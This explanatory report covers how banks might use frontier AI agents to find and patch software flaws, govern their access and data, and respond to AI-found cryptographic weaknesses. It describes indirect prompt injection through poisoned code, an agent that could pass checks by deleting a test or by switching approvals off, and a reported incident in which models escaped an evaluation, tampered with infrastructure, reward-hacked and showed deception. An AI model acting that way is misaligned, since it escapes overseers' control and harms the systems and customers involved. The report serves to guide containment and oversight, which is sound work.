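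Banks can also combine harnesses under an orchestration layer, software that sends each task to the most suitable tool. One tool might look for flaws and another check them. This makes the bank less dependent on any one supplier, but the layer needs credentials for every tool it directs, so an attacker who took it over could gain access to all of them.

When the scan starts, the agent reads the files, runs conventional scanners and tries attacks. The Bank of England reports a general view that it is riskier to put a model directly into production networks, the live systems that serve customers, especially if the model's cyber safeguards have been removed. Banks with approved access to the strongest models often have them without these safeguards. Firms are therefore trying isolated copies of their systems. The copy in this example contains only invented customers, and its only outside connection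 is to the model.

Someone may have hidden instructions to the agent in a code comment or a document, which is called indirect prompt injection. Woodward and Rogoyski describe poisoned code repositories that cause AI agents to spread malicious code into other programs. The bank's transfer program includes open-source parts written by outsiders, so some of what the agent reads could contain such instructions. An agent that can't reach the internet or write to the real code can do little harm if it follows them, although it may miss flaws.

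Suppose the scan produces 40 findings, one of which is the approval error. The Bank reports benefits from using several agents, each specialising in one type of flaw, and having them compare findings before an engineer sees them. But agents that share a model may share its mistakes, and models sometimes invent results. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers' AI agent exaggerated and made up so many results that the attackers had to check its work by hand.

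To check that the approval error is real, an engineer logs in to the test copy as one invented customer and tries to approve another's transfer. If the previous nine findings were false alarms, the engineer may be tempted to dismiss the tenth without testing it.

The agent then writes a patch that allows only the person who entered a transfer to approve it. The patch stops the attack, and an engineer reading it might well accept it. But the bank's business customers often have one employee enter payments and another approve them, and the patch would stop those companies from paying wages. The testing team finds the problem because it has a test for business accounts. The agent is not allowed to change that test, because it could then make the patch pass by deleting the test.

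The operations team releases the corrected patch to 1% of customers, waits a day and then extends it to the rest, keeping the old version ready in case of trouble. Finally, an engineer repeats the original attack to confirm that it no longer works. The FCA lists such "evidence of closure" as one possible bottleneck when repairs speed up.

Dealing with one approval error took a security engineer, a developer, several testers and an operations team. The Bank of England expects firms to need a mix of these skills, plus people who understand AI, and thinks people and repair capacity may limit the use of frontier AI as much as the model does. It adds that some suppliers have fewer engineers than the firms they serve, so a bank may confirm a flaw in a supplier's product faster than the supplier can fix it.

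### Who holds the code and the findings

After the scan, copies of the code and the findings may exist in the bank's own records, the harness supplier's systems and the developer's servers. The findings are more dangerous than the code because an attacker who steals source code still has to search it for flaws, whereas a list of validated findings shows where each flaw is and often includes a working exploit.

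Anthropic keeps security customers' data for 30 days by default. A bank that has 300 confirmed flaws and repairs 25 a week would fix only about 107 of them in that time, so a thief who copied the list just before Anthropic deleted it would still have more than 190 usable flaws. If the bank scans continually, Anthropic will always hold the past month's findings, which are the ones the bank is least likely to have repaired.

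Monitoring may also lead the developer's staff to look at a bank's code, because a security scan resembles an attack and is more likely than ordinary work to trigger the developer's alarms. The bank should assume that staff could read whatever they investigate, and its contract should specify who may do so and whether the developer will tell the bank.

A foreign government could ask for the data too. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities use a warrant or similar order to obtain data that an American provider controls, even if the provider stores it in the bank's own country. Deleting the data offers better protection than storing it locally, since a provider can't hand over what it no longer has. No bank appears to have reported losing code or findings in this way, but a bank might never learn of a secret order.

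The bank's choice of where to run the model determines how many of these risks it faces.

| Arrangement | Who could read the code and findings | Terms for keeping data | Who could receive a US order for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer, and sometimes a cloud company | Anthropic: 30 days by default. Google's promise to Japan's largest banks: no storage and no training on their data | The developer or the cloud company |
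| Open-weight model in a private cloud (machines reserved for one customer) | The bank and, in principle, the cloud company | The bank decides, within its cloud contract | The cloud company, if it is American |
| Open-weight model on the bank's own machines | The bank and its contractors | The bank decides | The bank, if it comes under US jurisdiction |

A bank can encrypt the files it stores in a private cloud and keep the keys, but this gives limited protection because the model needs readable text. Some newer chips can shield data in memory from the cloud company while the model uses it, at extra cost and effort.

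Banks have fewer options with Mythos than the table suggests, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights, and its promised version that stores data on the customer's own systems is not ready. A bank that wants the strictest control over its code is therefore mostly limited to weaker models. A reasonable compromise is to use a hosted model for code whose exposure would do limited damage and an open-weight model on the bank's own machines for the most sensitive programs, although the open-weight model may miss more flaws in them.

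The bank can also withhold details from a hosted model. The model needs the logic of the transfer program, but not the bank's name or its server addresses. Leaving these out makes a stolen finding harder to use, though function names and comments may still identify the bank. The master list of flaws should stay on the bank's own systems, accessible only to the people fixing the flaws.

A bank may not have the right to send some of its code to an AI company. Licences for banking software commonly forbid customers who have the source code to disclose it, and using a hosted model means sharing the code with another company. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful buyer may decompile a program, which means reconstructing readable code from the finished product, where this is necessary to correct errors that affect how it works. The buyer must still respect the contract,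 and the case did not address sending the result to an AI company. A bank would be safer asking the supplier for written permission, or asking the supplier to run the scan and share the results. Running an open-weight model on the bank's own machines avoids disclosure but may still break a ban on reverse engineering.

### What the agent may do

The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) regulates banks and other firms in Dubai's international financial centre. In October it published *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper on AI agents and cyber resilience written with the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative. Like the Bank of England's article, the paper is a contribution to discussion and creates no requirements. It concentrates on what a bank's deployed system can reach, what authority it has and which critical operations it could affect. The DFSA groups the controls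 a bank needs under four headings.

| Heading | What the bank has to establish | In the payment scan |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Whether it can safely reduce a risk before somebody exploits it | Can it suspend some approvals while it tests the patch? |
| Reach | What it depends on beyond its direct suppliers | Do the scanner and the tool that checks its findings run on the same model? |
| Authority | Whether the system stays within its limits and produces the intended outcome | Could the agent satisfy a test without fixing the flaw? |
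| Trust | Whether it can work out what happened and recover reliably | If somebody stops the agent halfway, what has it already changed? |

The heading on authority distinguishes permitted actions from intended outcomes. An agent with permission to edit the transfer program could, without exceeding its authority, "fix" the approval error by switching approvals off. A list of permissions can't prevent that, so somebody has to check the result as well.

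To find flaws, an agent needs only read access to the code and freedom to attack a test copy. An agent that writes patches can work on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code that doesn't affect customers until somebody merges it. Letting the agent merge or install its own changes adds very little benefit. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, of AI risks to critical infrastructure, calls this kind of arrangement "bounded deployment". The agent has narrow permissions, reaches its tools through a controlled intermediary and works in isolation, while people approve important steps and can reverse them.

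International guidance is moving in the same direction. The Financial Stability Board's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), issued in June, included several controls specific to agents. Certavixx Technologies, a supplier that commented on the draft, lists them as individual identifiers, prohibited actions, approval checkpoints, two-person authorisation for financial transactions, audit trails and kill switches.

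Giving each agent its own identifier and account lets the bank tell from its logs which agent changed a file. If five agents share an engineer's account, nobody can tell them apart or block only one. The logs should record every tool an agent uses and every change it makes, and the agent should not be able to edit them. The logs need the same protection as the list of flaws because they contain much of the same information.

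A kill switch should work without the agent's cooperation. Typing "stop" into the agent's instructions is a poor safeguard because the agent may misunderstand. Cancelling its credentials and cutting its network connection will work even then. Stopping an agent partway through a change can also leave systems inconsistent. If it has patched two of three servers when somebody cuts it off, the payment system may process the same transfer in two different ways. Al Bayan's *«دبي للخدمات المالية» و«كامبريدج للابتكار» تناقشان تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي على المرونة السيبرانية* (2026) explains that the DFSA counts control of unfinished activity as part of recovering from an incident. In the cautious arrangement above, the agent never touches the live servers, so the bank can throw away the half-finished branch.

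In its final guidance in October, the FSB asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB's reason was that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible, because an engineer told to make the approval error go away would know without being told that customers still need to be able to pay people, and an agent might not. FSB guidance does not bind banks, although national supervisors often follow it.

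### Human approval and speed

Approvals slow down a tool whose main attraction is speed, but for patches the delay is usually small. Reviewing 25 patches a week at an hour each would take an experienced engineer 25 hours, less than a full working week. Testing takes much longer, and the bank would have to test the patches even if nobody reviewed them.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 did not involve an AI agent, but it shows what a bank risks by releasing a software change everywhere at once. The security company sent a faulty update to all its customers at the same time and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and many of them needed repair by hand. The company's automated check had passed the file because of a bug, so a manager who relied on that check would probably have approved the release too. Sending the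 update to a small group of customers first would have revealed the fault while few machines were affected, and CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for such updates afterwards. If a bank has to choose between requiring a second person's approval and staging its releases, staging is therefore probably the better choice.

Human approval is also a weaker safeguard when reviewers stop checking carefully. Thapa and colleagues list automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine recommends, among the ways humans lose effective control. An engineer who has approved 200 good patches in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely. The bank could measure how often reviewers notice mistakes by occasionally giving them a deliberately flawed patch in a test environment. It could also have a second AI system check the first. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB's draft points banks towards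 this approach as human oversight reaches its limits. A second system doesn't get tired, but if it runs on the same model, it may approve the first one's mistakes.

The case for letting AI act alone is much stronger during an attack. If an intruder can move from an employee's laptop to the payment system in ten minutes, an approval that takes twenty would come too late to stop them. In May, a joint statement from the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury suggested that firms consider automated defences that work at a speed comparable to AI-driven attacks.

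A bank can approve some of an agent's actions in advance. It might let the agent disconnect up to five laptops or freeze a suspicious login session, since staff can undo either within minutes, but require a person's decision before it disconnects the payment gateway. The limit of five matters because an attacker who understood the defence could trigger it deliberately to make the bank shut down its own machines. Certavixx argues for setting controls by how much authority an agent has, how much harm it could do, how reversible its actions are, and how widely and quickly they would spread. The company sells technology to firms facing these rules, but its criteria fit this example well.

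The DFSA paper warns that actions which protect one institution can worsen disruption when many institutions take them at once. If the agents of 20 banks all automatically disconnected the same payments supplier at the first sign of trouble, customers would lose the service even if the supplier could have contained the problem.

At least one of the most advanced banks is still cautious about letting AI agents work alone for long periods. Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, has spoken publicly of plans for 2026 to deploy agents that work alone for hours. The Asian Banker reports that he thought security concerns meant agents running for longer were not yet ready for corporate use.

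### When a test environment fails to contain a model

Most of these precautions assume that a test environment will contain the agent. OpenAI assumed the same in July, before its models got out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face's live systems. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that weeks earlier OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that evaluations at Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute have also led to unauthorised activity against other organisations' systems.

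Woodward and Rogoyski call the incident a human failure of containment, because people had switched off the safeguards and built the inadequate isolation. They reject the claim, made in much of the press coverage, that OpenAI's models had gone rogue. In their view, the models followed their instructions to find complicated routes through a computer system, and the operators had not reliably enforced any boundary.

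This is a convincing judgement about responsibility, especially given the missed warnings, but it is an incomplete explanation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers gaps in safeguards, but also hard tasks that offered no safe way to give up and the models' own behaviour, including tampering with infrastructure and reward hacking (getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend). A model that had stopped when it got stuck might never have looked for a way out.

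The practical advice for a bank is much the same on either account. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems without owning a frontier model. The test copy of the payment system should contain no password that works anywhere else, and someone should be responsible for responding when an agent tries a blocked connection. The bank should also let the agent report failure, and not reward it only for finding something. An escaped agent could reach the real payment system or another company's network. If the bank had asked for the safeguards to be removed, it could hardly blame the developer.

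In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October launch because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty in staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

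The decision is some evidence that developers' tests work and that a developer will act on them at a commercial cost. But a bank can't see most of those tests, and it must expect that a model that passed them may sometimes exceed its authority. A newer model could be better at finding flaws but worse at staying within its task, so a bank should repeat its own containment tests before each upgrade and keep the previous version available. It also shouldn't base its repair schedule on an unreleased model.

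### Staff who use AI without permission

None of these controls apply when an engineer pastes code into a public chatbot. This is known as shadow AI, the use of AI tools an organisation has not approved. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) examines it at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water systems. The CSIRO team interviewed 32 people, mostly executives and senior managers, between December 2025 and April 2026.

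Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations reported unapproved use of AI tools. The exception had blocked public AI tools early. Some interviewees thought 80–90% of staff were involved, and the users included administrators with special access to systems. Most users wanted help with writing, summaries or research, but some used the tools for code. One organisation's logs showed "a huge volume of documents" going into ChatGPT. At another, monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. A third organisation had a privacy breach after staff shared code that contained personal information. Interviewees described no major harm or malicious intent.

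The study didn't include any banks, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues caution that practice may differ in finance. They relied on what managers knew and were willing to admit, so the 80–90% figure is only an impression. Nobody reported unapproved agents, which is reassuring for the period, but managers may be the last to hear about an agent an engineer has set up. The interviews also ended just as far more capable models were arriving.

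If an engineer at a bank uses a personal chatbot account to check the transfer program, the bank's retention terms do not apply and the bank has no log of what the engineer sent. The bank may also have broken a supplier's licence without knowing it. If the chatbot finds the approval error, a description of an unrepaired flaw in the bank's payment system is stored in an account that the bank cannot inspect or delete.

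Some unapproved use starts with suppliers rather than staff. Interviewees described suppliers switching on AI features in products the organisation had already approved, leaving security teams to catch up. A bank could restrict its official scanner while a new assistant in its code editor sends the same files elsewhere. It can reduce this risk by requiring suppliers by contract to get permission before turning on such features.

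Blocking also has limits, because staff can photograph a screen or use their own phones. Several interviewees feared that bans would lead staff to hide their use. Many organisations preferred to monitor use, train their staff and provide an approved tool. Approved tools reduced unapproved use but didn't end it, particularly where staff found them less capable. A bank therefore has reason not to restrict its official model so tightly that engineers can't do their work with it, since those with many flaws to fix have the strongest motive to look for a better one.

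## The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks use the same kinds of cryptography for payments and customer logins, but neither company said which algorithms are affected. Banks around the world therefore depended on two American companies and the US government to learn that the problem existed.

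In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say their researchers found the weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography don't share the weaknesses.

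### Where banks use public-key cryptography

When a customer opens a banking app, the phone and the bank's server must agree on a shared secret to encrypt their messages, over a network that others can watch. Public-key cryptography makes this possible. Each side has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. Banks also use these keys for digital signatures. A bank signs a payment instruction with its private key, and the recipient uses the bank's public key to check who sent the instruction and that nobody has altered it.

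Both uses depend on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the two main older methods, uses multiplication. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but it takes longer to work back from 3,233 to the two primes. RSA-2048 uses a number with 617 digits, and no publicly known method can find its two primes in a practical time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other, uses a different calculation and needs much shorter keys.

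An attacker who could forge a bank's signatures might approve transfers in its name or send its computers a malicious software update. An attacker who could break key agreement could also read old traffic that had been recorded. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A stolen payment instruction is worth little after a month, but customers' identity documents stay useful for many years. If a bank replaces its algorithms in 2031 and must keep such records secret for ten years, the old algorithms must remain secure until 2041, because someone may have recorded a file sent on the last day they were in use.

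Post-quantum standards are replacements for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer would break. They run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks from a quantum one. The US standards agency, NIST, published the first of them in 2024. The main two, ML-KEM for key agreement and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

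The joint statement says the secret weaknesses are unrelated to four papers on lattices that Anthropic had published five days earlier, on 30 November. Those papers describe a theoretical advance against the mathematics behind the new standards. Anthropic said the method broke nothing in practice but made the company "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain's NCSC also found no practical threat, because an attack would need too much computing power.

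Banks should still move to the new standards, because quantum computers will be a problem for the older algorithms, and some already have problems. But the lattice papers are a good reason not to build another generation of systems around a single algorithm. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends designing systems so that their owners can change algorithms quickly.

### Why replacement takes years

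A bank first has to find every place where it uses the old algorithms, including suppliers' products and connections to other banks. Many are in equipment that is hard to update, such as cash machines. The new algorithms also take up more space. An ordinary elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, which may not fit in an old message format or on a small chip.

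Both ends of a connection have to upgrade. If one bank upgrades its payment gateway and 30 of its 200 partners do not, it must either keep accepting the old algorithm from those 30 or stop exchanging payments with them. Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) points out that one infrastructure provider's progress can also determine how quickly several banks upgrade.

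| Organisation | Timetable |
|---|---|
| UK organisations in general | Plans by 2028, priority systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
| Systemically important UK financial firms | Faster than the general timetable, with no published date |
| US federal agencies | Most important systems by 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures; the rest by 2035 |
| US national security systems | New purchases must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027 |
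| Google | 2029 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |

The dates for federal agencies come from *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), but Otto reports that the whole federal deadline moved from 2035 to 2030. Under either account, the federal deadlines do not bind commercial banks. Meghji (2026) argues in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?* that the hardest deadline for American banks comes from the Swift payment network and foreign supervisors. American banks, too, therefore depend on decisions made abroad, although these decisions set deadlines that the banks can read.

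Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their cryptographic algorithms over several years and now expect to finish within about seven months. They have newer systems than most banks and fewer old connections to maintain. They also know which algorithms have the weaknesses, so they can replace those first.

CFi.CN's *AI威胁银行加密安全* (2026), a Chinese news summary, cites an estimate by the consultancy BCG that the upgrade will cost British banks $625 million to $1.2 billion. It also reports that HSBC told all its technology staff to spend the rest of the year strengthening cyber defences. The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn* reports that a survey cited by Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, found that some institutions had no action plan.

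### Who knew, and when

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" | Anthropic and OpenAI find the weaknesses and tell the US government |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers, having shown them to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers |
| 1 December | Katharine Braddick, head of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, tells Parliament that banks need contingency plans |
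| 2 December | The NSA calls for faster migration; the Bank of England presses lenders to move quickly |
| 3 December | British officials confirm an undisclosed discovery |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that their models made it |

The NSA told the owners and suppliers of the US government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the move. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. On the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the NSA's call.

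Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes The Register's report that British officials had confirmed the discovery and saw no immediate threat. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) adds that the United States had briefed the NCSC, which judged the discovery new and valid. The confirmation is useful because it comes from a second government's experts, though they relied on the US for the information. The date of the briefing is not public.

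According to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026), Braddick was responding to the lattice papers, so the remarks are not evidence that British bank supervisors knew of the secret findings. A day later, the Bank of England spoke to lenders at the first meeting of its Systemic Resilience Council, which brings together senior industry figures. Two people briefed on the discussion told Reuters that the Bank wanted lenders to move as quickly as possible. But Clancy (2026) had reported on 30 November, in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*, that the Bank had already urged speed at an industry roundtable. It isn't clear which algorithms the secret findings concern, or whether the Bank knew about them on either occasion.

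No public account shows whether the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, Swift, the card networks or any individual bank received a confidential warning, or when. At least one technology company did receive one: Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something."

The incomplete warnings caused considerable confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in security companies rose. A US official felt the need to say that "bank accounts are not being drained". Such rumours are dangerous for banks even when the cryptography remains secure, because worried customers may withdraw their money.

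### Guessing the algorithm

The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several widely used methods and suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, quoted by Tsai, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, while RSA might be safe for now. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), which is consistent with Valsorda's inference but doesn't confirm it. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA had not approved any of the methods on its removal list for these networks, so the list may only repeat existing rules.

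If Valsorda is right, the news about RSA-2048 is less reassuring than it sounds. In a typical secure web connection, the server can prove its identity with RSA while the two sides use an elliptic curve to agree on a shared secret. An eavesdropper who could break the curve could read the session without breaking RSA, unless the connection also used a post-quantum method, as many now do.

Confirming which algorithm is weak would help a bank a great deal, because it could upgrade the affected connections first. For example, a bank might have 400 connections to upgrade, 100 of which use the weak algorithm, and enough engineers to upgrade 100 a quarter. With the algorithm confirmed, it could protect all 100 in the first quarter. If it instead upgraded connections in random order, about 75 of the weak ones would remain at the end of that quarter, and it would need a full year to be sure of reaching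 them all.

### Disclosure without a patch

Coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling a program's maintainers about a flaw before the public, depends on a small group being able to write a patch in secret. No such group can fix a weakness in a shared cryptographic standard. NIST can withdraw or replace the standard, but it can't change the equipment in banks, phones and payment terminals. Millions of people need to act, so telling all of them amounts to telling the public. The usual 90 days of secrecy is also far too short, since a bank that needs five years to replace an algorithm would be about 5% of the way through by the end of it.

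The attack on HAWK, published in July, shows how much easier disclosure is before anyone relies on an algorithm. HAWK was a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. In about 60 hours, and at a cost of about $100,000, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Halving a strength of 128 bits would cut an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64 (about 18 billion billion), which a well-funded attacker might manage.

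Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on the HAWK scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that such a result is extremely easy to check, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). No bank had to change anything, because nobody was using HAWK.

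Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, since the world was still choosing and testing its new algorithms. That is convincing for candidates such as HAWK, but much less comforting for algorithms that banks already use, because publishing an attack would help criminals years before the last bank had finished replacing them.

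### Secrecy or earlier notice

Keeping the method secret is easy to defend, because banks can replace the algorithm without knowing how the attack works and the details would help attackers a great deal. The two companies have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks.

But secrecy is less useful if others will soon find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI reached their findings separately, and their statement points out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Others may therefore be getting closer to the same findings while banks go without useful information.

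Whether to publish the names of the algorithms is a harder question. Publishing them would let banks set priorities, but it would also show attackers where to look. Valsorda's guess has already given attackers a hint, though confirmation would be more useful to someone deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on a search. Telling only central banks and payment networks, in confidence, would avoid most of this problem, but each additional recipient could leak the names. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five recipients and 87% with 200. That is a reason to brief only a few central banks and network operators, which could then tell banks what to replace first without explaining why.

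It also matters which governments learn of a weakness first. The NSA protects American government systems and spies on foreign communications, so it could use a weakness that other countries don't know about. There is no evidence that it did so here, and the companies have not said whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses in practice. But the US government, which had decided in June who could use Anthropic's models, also had a say in when other countries' banks heard about a flaw in systems they run themselves. A European bank with its own data centre and an open-weight model would have been no better informed.

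An international body could set rules for sharing such findings, and the Financial Stability Board would be an obvious candidate for finance. On 3 December its deputy secretary general, Martin Moloney, explained that this would be difficult because governments treat these risks as matters of national security and may disagree about what to do. He expected national cybersecurity centres to play an important part, which would suit countries that Washington chooses to brief. For other countries, the most useful safeguard may be their own cryptanalysts, who can look for weaknesses and check other people's claims. Employing them would cost far less than building a frontier model.
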